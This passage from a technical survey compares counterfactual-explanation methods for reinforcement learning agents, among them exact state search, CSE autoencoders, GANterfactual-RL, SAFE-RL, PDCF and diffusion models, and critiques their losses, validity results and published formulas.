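The nearest counterfactual can also be close when the region is large. In the 125-state case, moving the taxi one cell makes the agent go West, because the query state lies at the edge of a very large region. A user who saw only the nearest counterfactual might think the decision is fragile.

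This matters for the second test, which uses MiniGrid, another collection of small grid worlds. The Farama Foundation's *Empty* documentation describes a bare room where the agent turns left, turns right or moves forward until it reaches a green goal square. Elashkin and Grumberg used a 6 by 6 room and an agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. When the agent is at (1,2) facing down and the goal is at (4,4), the agent moves forward. The region has 16 states, which form a corridor. Shifting the agent one cell sideways makes it turn, as it should.

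At (2,1), with the goal in the same place, the agent also moves forward, but the region has only two states. Moving the agent up one cell makes it turn right. Elashkin and Grumberg call the decision brittle and attribute it to a lack of confidence. They may be right, but the region's size doesn't prove it. A PPO policy assigns a probability to each action, and the search uses only the action chosen, so the agent could be almost certain in all of these states. In an empty room, turning a cell earlier or later may also add only a step or two. Their more convincing finding is that in some states, a change of orientation would make the agent turn into a wall. This is clearly a mistake, and it had not shown up in the agent's average score.

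### Where exact search breaks down

The full search needs more time and memory as the region and its border grow, because the program queries the agent once for each state and has to store all the states. The best-trained agents can therefore take the most computation to explain, at least where good training produces large regions. The shortened version avoids this if a counterfactual is close by. If the nearest one is several steps away, the number of states to check rises steeply with each step. Elashkin and Grumberg tested only Taxi and the empty room, both tiny, and did not test the explanations on people.

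A subtler limit is that the search is exact only relative to the factors the user chose, because they determine what counts as a small change. In Taxi, moving the passenger from Red to Yellow is a distance of 1, because the passenger's location is a category. Moving the taxi between the same two places is a distance of 4. If the user had described the passenger's location by row and column too, the two distances would be equal, and moving the passenger to Yellow would no longer be one of the nearest counterfactuals. The distance also ignores walls. The cells (0,1) and (0,2) are neighbours, but a wall separates them, so driving from one to the other takes five moves. Elashkin and Grumberg accept this deliberately, because they want to probe the policy even in states that can't occur in play.

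Exactness becomes a drawback when the factors are raw pixels. Changing one number in the standard Atari input by one brightness level gives up to 56,448 neighbours, and there are up to 1.6 billion states at distance 2. Even with unlimited computing power, the search would only find an adversarial example. Elashkin and Grumberg say only that counterfactuals built from pixels may be less interpretable, which seems too mild.

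For Atari, the obvious remedy is to describe the screen as a list of objects. *OCAtari* (2023) extracts such lists from the console's memory. An earlier tool, AtariARI, gave the memory locations that hold each object's properties, but these are not always enough, because a game may shift objects when it draws them. *OCAtari* therefore computes the positions on the screen and checks whether each object still exists. In principle, a search like STACHE could then move a ghost by one unit or delete it. This would work most directly for an agent trained on the object lists. For an agent that plays from the screen, the altered list would first have to be turned back into a picture.

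## Editing a frame through an autoencoder

Counterfactual State Explanations (CSE) was the first method to redraw an Atari frame so that the agent would choose a different action. Olson and colleagues published it in 2019 and revised it in 2021. Later methods get better results, partly by fixing faults in this design.

CSE represents a frame as a short code for the scene and a list of the agent's action probabilities. Training removes clues to the agent's action from the code, and a network learns to reconstruct the frame from both the code and the probabilities. To make a counterfactual state, CSE keeps the code, changes the probabilities and uses the network to generate a new frame.

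### A code for the scene without the action

CSE starts with a fully trained agent and doesn't alter it. Olson and colleagues treat the agent's network as two parts, split just before the last layer. The first part, *A*, turns the frame stack into a vector *z* = *A*(*s*), which holds the information the agent uses to choose an action. The last layer, π, turns *z* into a probability for each action, so the whole agent is π(*A*(*s*)). In the 2019 version, *z* has 256 numbers. Because CSE needs *z* and the weights of the last layer, it isn't model-agnostic.

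An encoder *E* compresses the current frame into 16 numbers, and a generator *G* rebuilds the frame from those numbers and the action probabilities. The two train together to minimise the squared error between the real and the rebuilt frame, averaged over the training set *X*:

$$L_{AE} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{s \in X} \lVert G(E(s), \pi(A(s))) - s \rVert_2^2$$

This loss alone produces a useless generator. The positions of the ship, the enemies and the shots largely determine the agent's action, so a good code for the scene already encodes the action. *G* can therefore rebuild the frame from *E*(*s*) without using the probabilities, in which case changing them doesn't change the frame.

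Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017) had the same problem with photographs of faces in *Fader Networks*. They wanted to add glasses or a smile by changing one number, but without further constraints the decoder learned to ignore that number. They therefore removed the attribute from the code, so that the decoder had to get it from the number. Olson and colleagues adopted this method.

CSE removes the action with a discriminator *D*, which learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from the code:

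$$L_D = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{s \in X} \lVert D(E(s)) - \pi(A(s)) \rVert_2^2$$

The encoder trains against it. Its loss falls as the discriminator's prediction becomes less certain, which the entropy *H* measures:

$$L_{Adv} = -\frac{\lambda}{|X|}\sum_{s \in X} H(D(E(s)))$$

The parameter λ weights this aim against accurate reconstruction of the frame. Olson and colleagues call the code action-invariant when it no longer contains anything that helps predict the action. The generator *G* must then use the probabilities, because they are the only information it has about what distinguishes a frame where the agent shoots from one where it moves right. Olson and colleagues feed the probabilities into every layer of *G*, not only the first, so that they are more likely to affect the output.

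Six probabilities can't carry much information about a scene. The agent may move right because a target is on that side or because a shot is falling towards it, and the probabilities can be the same in both cases. A generator trained on squared error minimizes its error by drawing the average of all the frames that fit its input, so it may draw both objects faintly. The generator also learns what usually accompanied an action in recorded play, which isn't necessarily what caused the action.

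### Action probabilities the agent could produce

To ask for "move right", Olson and colleagues change *z* until the last layer favours that action. They do this to give *G* a list of action probabilities that the agent would produce in some plausible internal state. A list with probability 1 for "move right" and 0 for the rest may look nothing like the agent's real output, and they expected it to lead to unrealistic frames.

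Changing *z* directly runs into the holes that any ordinary latent space has, where no real frame maps. Olson and colleagues therefore train a second autoencoder, which compresses the agent's vectors instead of pictures. Its encoder *E_W* turns *z* into a new code *z_w*, which has 128 numbers in the 2019 version, and its decoder *D_W* restores *z*:

$$L_{WAE} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{s \in X} \lVert D_W(E_W(z)) - z \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{MMD}$$

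The first term makes the restoration accurate. The second, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two sets of samples differ. This type of network, a Wasserstein autoencoder, normally uses it to keep the codes close to a fixed, smooth distribution, which leaves fewer holes in the space of codes. Olson and colleagues also chose this type because it tends to keep similar vectors close together.

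A 2019 study compared the full method with a stripped-down version that had no encoder, discriminator or Wasserstein autoencoder. In that version, the generator rebuilt the frame straight from *z*, and the search changed *z* directly to raise the probability of the target action. Its frames were clearly unrealistic, and people rated them far below those of the full method. Because the stripped-down version lacked all three parts, the comparison doesn't show which of them made the difference.

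### Generating the counterfactual state

With all the networks trained, CSE generates a counterfactual state in four steps:

1. Compute the scene code *E*(*s*) and the code of the agent's vector, *E_W*(*A*(*s*)).
2. Starting from the second code, use gradient descent to find a nearby code *z_w*\* that favours the target action *a′*.
3. Decode *z_w*\* and apply the agent's last layer, which gives the new action probabilities π(*D_W*(*z_w*\*)).
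4. Give *G* the original scene code and the new probabilities, and keep the frame it draws as *s′*.

Ideally, the second step would find the closest code for which *a′* is the agent's most probable action. That condition is either met or not, so it gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Olson and colleagues replace it with a term that falls as the target action becomes more probable:

$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w} \; \lVert z_w - E_W(A(s)) \rVert_2^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(D_W(z_w), a')\bigr)$$

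Here π(*D_W*(*z_w*), *a′*) is the probability of the target action. The first term keeps the new code close to the old one, and the second raises this probability.

### Whether the change is still minimal

In the strict version, the best code lies right where the target action becomes the most probable. The relaxed version minimizes the unweighted sum of two quantities on different scales, so its solution can fall well short of that point or far beyond it.

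A simple case shows both outcomes. Suppose an agent has two actions and gives the target action a probability of 12%, which corresponds to log-odds of −2. Suppose also that moving the code a distance *r* in the best direction raises the log-odds by *kr*. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$r = \frac{k\,p}{2}$$

where *p* is the probability of the target action at distance *r*. If *k* is 4, the agent's choice flips at a distance of 0.5, but the minimum lies at about 2.0, four times as far, where *p* is 99.7%. If *k* is 1, the choice flips at a distance of 2.0, but the minimum lies at 0.06, where *p* has only reached 13%.

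In the first case, the search overshoots because log(1 − *p*) falls without limit as *p* approaches 1, so making the agent more certain keeps lowering the objective. This pushes the probabilities towards 1 for one action and 0 for the rest, which Olson and colleagues wanted to avoid. In the second case, the search stops short because the size of this term's gradient with respect to the log-odds is proportional to *p*. The gradient is therefore smallest for the actions the agent is least likely to take, which are often the ones a viewer asks about. Wachter and colleagues' search avoids stopping short by raising the weight on the target until the output is close enough.

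In practice, the result also depends on when the descent stops. An implementation that stops as soon as the target action becomes the most probable can't overshoot by much. When Huber and colleagues reran the published code, generating a frame took an average of 6.2 seconds for the normal Space Invaders agent, with a standard deviation of 9.7 seconds, and an average of 0.02 seconds for a flawed version of the agent. These uneven times suggest that the number of steps varies a lot, as it would if the code stopped when a condition was met rather than after a fixed number.

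Even a perfect search would not minimise the visible change, because it measures distance between codes of the agent's internal vector. The code affects the new frame only through the action probabilities, so two codes that lead to the same probabilities produce the same frame, however far apart they are. In Space Invaders the six probabilities add up to 1, so five free numbers determine everything CSE can change in a given frame.

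None of the losses compares *s′* with *s*. The two frames look alike because *G* generates both from the same scene code, and because a small change in the probabilities usually changes its output only a little. Olson and colleagues (2021) note that the closest latent point often changes little or nothing in the frame. A strictly minimal change to the code could therefore be useless to a viewer, and going further than necessary may help. But the viewer can't assume every visible change was needed to alter the action.

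### Setting λ

The choice of λ affects the picture more than the search does, or at least more obviously. With a low λ, the scene code keeps most of the information about the action, so *G* relies little on the probabilities and the changes may be too small to see. With a high λ, the encoder discards so much of the scene that *G* produces distorted frames.

Olson and colleagues used a λ of 20 in 2019. In 2021 they tried a range of values and chose 50 for most agents and 100 for the flawed Space Invaders agent, which can't see the player's ship. These values don't carry over to other methods, because they depend on how each method scales its losses. Lample and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001, increasing it gradually to that value over the first 500,000 training steps because otherwise the discriminator affected the encoder too strongly.

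Their results on faces show how hard it is to change an attribute and keep the picture realistic. When the network switched a smile on or off, people recognised the new expression in 97% of the images but took only 31% of them for real photographs. When it opened or closed the mouth, people took 79% for real photographs but recognised the change in only 66%. Both results came from the same method, so a λ that works for one change may not work for another. In a game, moving the ship and removing an enemy might need different values, but CSE uses a single λ for every change.

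The flawed agent's higher λ makes the two Space Invaders agents harder to compare, because a viewer who sees larger changes in one agent's frames can't tell how much of the difference comes from the agent and how much from λ. The higher λ doesn't explain why the ship tends to stay in place in the flawed agent's frames, since it should make objects change more.

### Keeping the shots and showing the changes

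In the 2019 version, small objects such as shots often disappeared from the generated frames because they contribute little to the squared error. In a frame of 84 by 84 pixels where a white shot covers four pixels of a black background, leaving the shot out adds about as much to the error as getting the brightness of the whole screen wrong by 2.4%. The generator can therefore reduce the error as much by making tiny corrections to the background as by drawing the shot, even though the shot may decide whether the ship survives.

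For the 2021 version, Olson and colleagues added loss clipping, which stops errors below a threshold from influencing training. They set the threshold at 0.0001, the squared error of a pixel whose brightness is wrong by 1% of the full range. Once the background is that accurate, training concentrates on what the generator still draws badly, including the shots. Clipping doesn't depend on which objects matter to the agent, and it can't restore anything the scene code has lost. Larger objects can disappear too. Saulières shows a CSE frame from the game Pacman in which the Pacman character is missing.

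Because many of the changes are small, Olson and colleagues show the viewer a third image that highlights the differences between the query state and the counterfactual state. The highlights can include the generator's mistakes. If *G* fails to draw a shot, comparing *s′* with the real query state marks the shot as a change, even though *G* would have left it out for the original action too. Comparing *s′* with the rebuilt query state, *G*(*E*(*s*), π(*A*(*s*))), would remove this kind of error because both images would lack the shot, so the highlights would show only what the new probabilities changed.

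Neither comparison shows which highlighted changes affected the agent's choice, or even that the agent would choose the target action in the new frame.

### Why the new frame may not change the action

During training, *G* always receives the scene code and action probabilities of the same frame, and the loss compares its output with that frame. To generate a counterfactual state, CSE instead combines the scene code of one frame with the action probabilities of an imagined internal state. No real frame exists for this combination, so *G* is not trained on it and has to generalise from the pairs it was trained on.

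The search also doesn't check how the agent responds to the finished frame. It raises π(*D_W*(*z_w*), *a′*), the probability of the target action in the internal state decoded from *z_w*, but never computes π(*A*(*s′*)). *G* could therefore draw a frame that produces quite different internal activity in the agent, and CSE would not correct it.

When Huber and colleagues gave the finished frames to the agents, the agents chose the target action for only 17% to 28% of them. The researchers suggest that this is because CSE uses the agent's action only in the losses for its latent spaces, not to constrain the final pixels, and those losses mainly train the scene code to be action-invariant. The test may also have lowered the rate, because a stack of four identical frames shows no motion.

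The search objective comes from an earlier method that did evaluate the picture. Neal, Olson and colleagues, in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, wanted to teach a classifier to recognise when an image belongs to none of the classes it knows. They made training examples by starting from a known image, such as a photographed digit, and changing its code until the classifier no longer assigned it to any known class. Their objective also adds a squared latent distance to a term for the desired result:

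$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \lVert z - E(x) \rVert_2^2 + \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp C_K(G(z))_i\Bigr)$$

Here *C_K*(*G*(*z*))ᵢ is the classifier's score for class *i* on the decoded image *G*(*z*), so every step of the search uses the classifier's response to the decoded image. The second term can't fall below zero, so pushing the scores down further has less and less effect. CSE instead applies its second term to the agent's internal vector, and that term can fall without limit.

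In 2019, Olson and colleagues warned that the probability of *a′* in *s′* is a misleading measure of quality, because an obviously unrealistic frame or an invisible adversarial change can raise it. Their concern has some basis, since a generator trained to maximise that probability might learn to produce such frames. But the agent's response is still worth checking once a frame is finished. CSE could easily discard every frame that fails this check, although at the rates Huber and colleagues measured it would discard most of them.

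### An autoencoder trained on the agent's response

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the agent's response to the picture part of the training. Their autoencoder has three losses. The first measures the error in the rebuilt frame and gives more weight to pixels that strongly influence the agent, so that a small ball counts for more than the background. The second compares the agent's output for the real frame *s* with its output for the rebuilt frame *ŝ*:

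$$L_a(s) = \lVert A(s) - A(\hat{s}) \rVert_2^2$$

In this formula, *A* is the agent's final output, such as its value estimates for the actions, whereas in CSE it is the agent's internal vector. The third loss keeps the codes close to a smooth distribution.

To test the autoencoder, Rupprecht and colleagues had the agent play using only rebuilt frames. In Pong, the agent scored 14 with real frames and −8 with frames from an ordinary autoencoder, which tends to lose the ball. Weighting the pixels raised the score to 4, and adding the comparison of the agent's outputs brought it back to 14. In Q*bert, the full method reached only 31, compared with 64 for real frames. The extra loss terms helped, but the rebuilt frames could still lack something the agent needed.

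The method starts from a random code and searches for a frame with a property the user chooses, such as one in which the agent assigns a high value to braking or predicts a poor result for every action. It has no query state, so the frames it generates aren't counterfactual states. As in Neal and colleagues' method, the search evaluates the decoded picture at every step.

This exposed a flaw in an agent that played Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player must surface for air. For each action, Rupprecht and colleagues generated frames in which the agent valued that action highly. Many of the frames showed a nearly empty oxygen meter, including frames for actions other than moving up, the only sensible choice when the air runs out. They concluded that the agent hadn't learned why it needed to surface. When they then watched it play, it died mostly from suffocation rather than from collisions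 with enemies.

They trained an agent in a driving simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully, and then generated frames in which the agent expected a low future reward. The frames contained other cars, traffic lights and crossroads, but none showed the car about to hit a person. This was only weak evidence that the agent hadn't learned to avoid pedestrians, since the generator may have been unable to produce such frames. So they tested the agent among pedestrians who looked at their phones while crossing, and it ran them over.

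The same search could produce counterfactual states if it started from the code of a query state and penalised distance from that code. Unlike CSE, it would use the agent's response to the frame it was changing. The decoder would limit the adversarial noise the search could add, but wouldn't rule it out. The agent-response loss trains the decoder only on reconstructions of real frames, so the agent's response to an altered frame could still be accidental.

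## Translating a frame from one action to another with a GAN

GANterfactual-RL treats changing the agent's action as an image translation problem. Translation networks can turn a photo of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the background. To apply this to games, Huber and colleagues group recorded frames by the action the agent chose, then train a GAN to redraw a frame from one group so that it would fit into another. The method is simpler than CSE, doesn't need the agent's weights, and trains the generator on the target action directly.

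Each group of frames is a domain:

$$A_i = \{\, s \in S \mid \pi(s) = a_i \,\}$$

In Pacman, each of the five actions has its own domain, which contains the frames where the agent took that action, such as going up or left. Frames from two domains may differ in the ghosts, the pills or Pacman's position, and the GAN has to learn from examples which differences are associated with the action.

Many translation networks handle only one pair of domains, so translating between five actions would take ten networks. Huber and colleagues chose StarGAN, which Choi and colleagues designed in 2018 to translate between any two of several domains with a single generator. The generator *G* receives a frame *s* and a target action *a′* and returns the counterfactual state *s′* = *G*(*s*, *a′*) in one pass, whereas CSE runs a new gradient search for every frame.

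### The adversarial, classification and reconstruction losses

StarGAN's discriminator has two outputs. *D_src* scores how real a frame looks, and *D_cls* gives a probability for each action. The adversarial loss uses the score:

$$L_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_s[D_{src}(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[D_{src}(G(s,a'))] - \lambda_{gp}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\bigl[(\lVert\nabla_{\hat s} D_{src}(\hat s)\rVert_2 - 1)^2\bigr]$$

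The discriminator is trained to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it. The first two terms give the gap between the average scores of real and generated frames. The score has no upper limit, so the discriminator could keep widening the gap just by scaling up all its scores. The last term prevents this by penalising the discriminator if the slope of its score differs from 1 at *ŝ*, a random blend of a real and a generated frame. The penalty's weight, λ_gp, is 10.

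The classification loss has one version for each network:

$$L_{cls}^{a} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}[-\log D_{cls}(a \mid s)], \qquad L_{cls}^{a'} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))]$$

The discriminator minimises the first loss on recorded frames, so it learns to predict the agent's action. The generator minimises the second loss, so it learns to generate frames for which the discriminator predicts the target action.

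The reconstruction loss discourages changes that have nothing to do with the action:

$$L_{rec} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,a'}\bigl[\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1\bigr]$$

The generator translates the frame to the target action and then back to the original action, and the loss measures how much the result differs from the query state. This discourages unnecessary changes, such as rearranging the pills, because they would be hard to reverse when translating back.

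The two networks minimise these totals, with a weight of 1 for classification and 10 for reconstruction:

$$L_D = -L_{adv} + 1\cdot L_{cls}^{a}, \qquad L_G = L_{adv} + 1\cdot L_{cls}^{a'} + 10\cdot L_{rec}$$

Huber and colleagues kept StarGAN's original values for these weights. They trained on 200,000 batches of 16 frames and updated the discriminator five times for each generator update. They removed StarGAN's step of flipping training images from left to right, which works for faces but can produce Atari frames that are impossible in the game or call for a different action.

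Flipping also shows a gap in the reconstruction loss, which never compares *s′* with *s* and so doesn't penalize a large change that the generator can undo. Mirroring a whole Space Invaders frame would turn many "move left" frames into fairly convincing "move right" frames, and mirroring it again would restore the original exactly. All three losses could be low even though nearly every object had moved. StarGAN's generator probably can't learn to do this, because it builds each pixel mostly from nearby ones. If so, the changes stay small partly because of the network's design.

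Deleting a ghost is a much smaller change, but it's hard to undo because the new frame no longer shows where the ghost was. The generator can lower the loss by leaving a faint trace of the ghost, which the second pass can use to put it back in the right place. This might explain some of the artefacts that participants in the Pacman study complained about, though Huber and colleagues didn't test it.

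Small objects can disappear, as in CSE, despite the weight of 10. If the loss averages the error over all pixels and brightness runs from 0 to 1, losing an object that covers 0.5% of the frame adds at most 0.05 after weighting. Raising the discriminator's probability for the target action from 50% to 60% lowers the classification loss by 0.18, so permanently removing the object can reduce the generator's total loss.

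### A classifier that imitates the agent

These losses depend on the agent only through its recorded actions, not its network, so the method is model-agnostic. Huber and colleagues applied it to agents trained with three different algorithms without adapting it. It could also explain an agent that has been deleted, as long as the recording survives.

But the generator then learns to produce frames that *D_cls* assigns to the target action, and *D_cls* only imitates the agent, which may respond differently. When Huber and colleagues gave the generated frames to their agents, the agents chose the target action for 46% to 70% of them. These rates are well above those for CSE, but many frames still don't lead the agent to choose the target action, so they don't explain its choices.

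The classifier can be wrong about generated frames even if it predicts the agent's actions well on recorded ones. It learns only from recorded frames, so training doesn't correct it when the generator adds a pattern that makes it wrongly predict a left turn. The generator could therefore produce adversarial examples against the classifier, although the adversarial loss penalizes obvious noise.

The classifier may also rely on clues that the agent doesn't use. In Pacman, the character faces the way it is moving, and an agent that chooses "left" in a corridor is often already moving left, so the direction of the character's mouth helps to predict the action. A generator could make the classifier predict the target action by turning the character around, but this wouldn't affect the agent if its choice depends only on ghosts and pills.

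GAN methods for image classifiers often avoid this problem by adding the classifier under study to the generator's loss. Huber and colleagues point out that such additions often aren't model-agnostic. A simpler option would keep the method model-agnostic. During training, a program could give generated frames to the agent, record the actions it chooses, and add the frames to the training data for the GAN's classifier, labelled with those actions. This requires many queries to the agent but no access to its weights. Huber and colleagues use the agent's responses only to evaluate the finished frames.

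### One frame repeated four times

Huber and colleagues saved only the latest frame of each stack, reasoning that it generally influences the decision most. The generator therefore produces a single frame, which they test by giving the agent four copies of it.

In Pong, four copies of a frame show a motionless ball, which the agent almost never sees in play, so its response may have little to do with how it plays. The measured validity can therefore be too high or too low, because an edit might seem to work or fail only because the ball has stopped. A simple control would be to also give the agent four copies of the unedited query frame. If the agent already changes its action for those, the edit didn't cause the change.

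The missing frames also affect training. The agent chose each action using four frames, but the classifier must predict it from one. Identical Pong frames may therefore have different labels, depending on where the ball was heading. The classifier can at best learn how often each action occurs with a given frame. *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) similarly objects that using a single time step risks misleading labels, especially for training the discriminator.

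Some correct counterfactuals can't be shown in a single frame. If a Pong agent moves down because the ball is heading down, the smallest counterfactual may keep the latest frame and change only the three earlier ones, so that the ball is coming from below. A single-frame generator can't make this change, so it has to move the ball or the paddle instead.

### SAFE-RL: four frames and the agent in the loss

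For each recorded decision in SAFE-RL, Samadi and colleagues store the four grey frames the agent received and a colour version of the latest one for people to look at. The generator produces altered versions of all five together. The discriminator evaluates the frames as a set, so it can learn that cars don't jump from one lane to another between frames. No separate loss enforces realistic motion.

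The method also uses a saliency map *m*, which gives each pixel of a frame a value between 0 and 1. Higher values mark pixels that supposedly influence the agent more. Samadi and colleagues compute the map with Eigen-CAM, which finds the dominant pattern of activity in one of the network's convolutional layers and projects it back onto the image. The generator receives the frames, the map and the target action.

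SAFE-RL's generator comes from AttentionGAN, another image translation network. It produces new content for the whole picture and a mask that selects where to use it:

$$s' = \mathrm{Att} \odot \mathrm{Cont} + (1 - \mathrm{Att}) \odot s$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The generator copies the query state exactly where the mask Att is 0 and uses the new content where it is 1. StarGAN has to redraw every pixel, even those that should not change, so copying those pixels removes one source of smears and lost objects.

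The most important change is in the classification loss, where the agent replaces the classifier:

$$L_{cls} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[-\log \pi(a' \mid s')]$$

During training, the generator learns from the agent's actual response to its frames, so producing frames that fool only an imitation of the agent no longer helps it. The discriminator only has to assess how realistic frames are. Removing its classification task and making related changes cut the number of parameters by 43% compared with SAFE, the team's earlier method for image classifiers.

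The fuse loss limits changes outside the salient areas:

$$L_{fuse} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}\bigl[\lVert (s - s') \odot (1 - m) \rVert_1\bigr]$$

Changing a pixel by 100 brightness levels adds a penalty of 10 where the map is 0.9, and 90 where it is 0.1. The generator can still edit less salient pixels, but the penalty is larger. The fuse loss also compares *s′* with *s* directly, so it would heavily penalize mirroring the whole frame.

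The prediction loss fixes a shortcut that Samadi and colleagues noticed in SAFE. The generator outputs a saliency map *m′* for the altered frames as well as the frames themselves, and in SAFE it simply copied the map it had received. It used the same copy as its mask. SAFE-RL runs Eigen-CAM on the altered frames, giving *M*(*s′*), and penalises the difference:

$$L_{pred} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}\bigl[\lVert m' - M(s') \rVert_1\bigr]$$

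To lower this loss, the generator has to predict how the agent's saliency map will change along with the frame. Samadi and colleagues' own tests suggest that the prediction loss mainly raises validity, while the fuse loss mainly keeps the edits sparse.

The generator's total loss is then

$$L_G = L_{adv} + L_{cls} + 10\,L_{rec} + L_{fuse} + L_{pred}$$

where *L_adv* is minus the discriminator's average score for generated frames, and *L_rec* measures the error of the round trip for both the frames and the map. The published formula has two slips that matter to anyone reimplementing the method. It leaves out *L_rec*, although the paper gives its weight as 10, and it reverses the sign of *L_adv*, which would train the generator to make its frames look fake.

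### The price of SAFE-RL

SAFE-RL needs the agent's weights twice, once to compute the saliency maps and again to send the gradient of *L_cls* back through the agent to the generator. Samadi and colleagues therefore call the agent a "grey box". A regulator or customer who can only watch the agent act can't use the method. Generating four frames doesn't require the weights, so one could train GANterfactual-RL on whole frame stacks and keep it model-agnostic. That would fix the motion problem but not the classifier problem.

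Putting the agent in the loss also brings back the risk of adversarial examples, because adversarial attacks also use the agent's gradient to change pixels. The generator could learn to add a faint pattern that flips the action, and the fuse loss would only steer the pattern into the salient areas. The discriminator should catch some of these patterns, but a high validity score can't show whether it did. The agent also receives only the grey frames, so a pattern could appear in those and be missing from the colour frame that people see, unless the discriminator detects the mismatch.

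The saliency map is another weak point. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) reports that Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested popular saliency explanations of Atari agents in 2020 by altering the game itself, for example by mirroring the wall in Breakout. Many of the explanations failed these tests or contained no testable claim, and they concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring an agent than for explaining it. Eigen-CAM's map also doesn't depend on the action, so it can't show which pixels would favour "left" over "right". Samadi and colleagues apply one map to all four frames, although a moving ball is in a different place in each.

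If the map misses an object that matters, the fuse loss discourages the generator from changing it. A viewer who never sees the object change may then wrongly conclude that the agent ignores it. This is a particular problem for detecting flawed agents, because people can spot what an agent ignores by noticing which objects stay the same.

The published examples from a highway simulator are easy to read. When a DQN agent chose "Faster", the frames for "Left" showed cars blocking the lane ahead and the lane on the right. For "Right", cars blocked the left lane and the lane ahead, and for "Slower", cars surrounded the agent. Samadi and colleagues conclude that the agent's policy is rational, but one query state is little evidence for that, and the frame for the fourth alternative, "Idle", explains very little. It shows a car blocking the right lane, but the agent was already at top speed and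 considered "Idle" and "Faster" equally likely, so almost any edit might have made it choose "Idle".

### Editing a list of objects and redrawing the frame

The same team had earlier tried to avoid generating pixels altogether. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, search for the counterfactual in a short list of objects and let the simulator draw it. Their method, PDCF, has four steps:

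1. Train an agent, the teacher, on stacks of four images.
2. Train a small network, the student, to imitate the teacher from a list of object positions and, for cars, speeds.
3. Search for the smallest change to the list that makes the student choose another action.
4. Draw the changed list as images and check that the teacher chooses that action too.

Training a student to imitate a teacher's policy is called policy distillation. The student learns from the teacher's full output *v^T*, which contains the action values for a DQN agent, and not just from the chosen action. One of the losses they tested, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares the two networks' outputs as probabilities:

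$$L_{KL} = \sum_i \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{v_i^T}{\tau}\right) \ln \frac{\mathrm{softmax}(v_i^T/\tau)}{\mathrm{softmax}(v_i^S)}$$

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into probabilities, and the temperature τ controls how much it exaggerates the differences between them. For DQN agents, Samadi and colleagues set τ to 0.01. If two actions differ in value by only 0.05, the better one becomes about 150 times as probable, so the student learns a clear choice.

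Step 3 uses the search of Wachter and colleagues, which produced adversarial examples when applied to pixels. In Pong, the search works on only 16 numbers, enough for both paddles and the ball's two coordinates at four time steps. It can't add specks because none of the numbers can represent them. The simulator then draws ordinary balls and paddles, and the four frames can show motion.

Step 4 matters because a good imitation of a policy can still differ from it in individual states. Samadi and colleagues judge the student by its reward, but two policies can earn the same reward while choosing different actions. With the loss above, the student earned between 86% and 109% of the teacher's reward across three agents and three environments. The choice of loss can matter greatly, since the DQN student in Pong earned only 29% of the teacher's reward when trained with squared error instead. Because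 the method gives the finished frames to the teacher and rejects those that fail, a poor student mostly reduces the number of usable answers.

PDCF guarantees that a car looks like a car, which the GANs don't. Samadi and colleagues write that it guarantees plausible counterfactuals, but the search contains no traffic rules, and nothing in its formula stops it from placing two cars in the same spot or giving a car an impossible speed. When Wachter and colleagues used the same formula, one counterfactual gave a student a negative grade average. A complete guarantee would need limits on the values in the list.

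The method also needs an environment that provides both images and object lists and can draw the scene from a changed list. Driving simulators do this easily, but for Atari, *OCAtari* supplies only the lists. Outside simulation, usually no program can redraw the scene.

Because the counterfactuals lie close to the point where the agent switches actions, Samadi and colleagues also use them to extract rules. They describe each state by the time to collision with the cars on the left, ahead and on the right, in that order, and fit a decision tree. One published rule for a PPO agent gives "Right" if the times are below 7.34, 5.96 and 9.64. Another gives "Left" if they are below 10.48, 4.23 and 3.5. Both rules apply when the times are 5, 4 and 3, so they contradict each other. A decision tree can't produce overlapping rules, so the published ones must be missing some conditions. The approach may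 still be useful, but these rules don't describe the agent reliably.

Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to a language model that drives from text descriptions. In *DRIV-EX*, they search for small edits to the description of a traffic scene that change the model's driving decision. They report that their method produces valid, fluent counterfactuals more reliably than earlier methods and has exposed hidden biases in the model.

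### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have overtaken GANs for explaining image classifiers. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) calls them the standard because they produce high-quality images and their training is stable. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to an image. At each step it predicts the noise in the current image, and removing a little of that noise makes the image more realistic.

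To make a counterfactual, a program partly covers the original image with noise and then removes the noise while steering towards another class. For a game agent, the steered noise prediction could be

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - w\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{x_t} \log \pi(a' \mid \hat x_0)$$

Here *x_t* is the noisy frame stack at step *t*, ε_θ(*x_t*) is the model's noise prediction, σ_t is the amount of noise and *w* is the steering strength. The agent was never trained on noisy frames, so it receives *x̂*₀, the model's current estimate of the clean frames. The first term keeps the result looking like the game, and the second makes the target action more probable. Adding less noise at the start keeps the result closer to the query state.

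As far as the literature up to late 2026 shows, nobody has built such an explainer for a reinforcement learning agent. As with the GANs, its builders would have to choose between using the agent's weights and using only its recorded actions. Computing the gradient in the formula requires the weights. A team without them could train the diffusion model on frames labelled with recorded actions, but that model might produce frames that fit the labels without changing the agent's action.

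The closest existing work trains agents instead of explaining them. *Look Back* (2026) uses a diffusion model of Chrome Dino, the browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, to show what would have happened after a different action. It recovers the noise from which the model would have generated the observed frame, then generates the frame again from that noise with the other action. The random parts of the scene stay the same while the effect of the action changes. This could help an explainer, which also has to keep everything unrelated to the action fixed.

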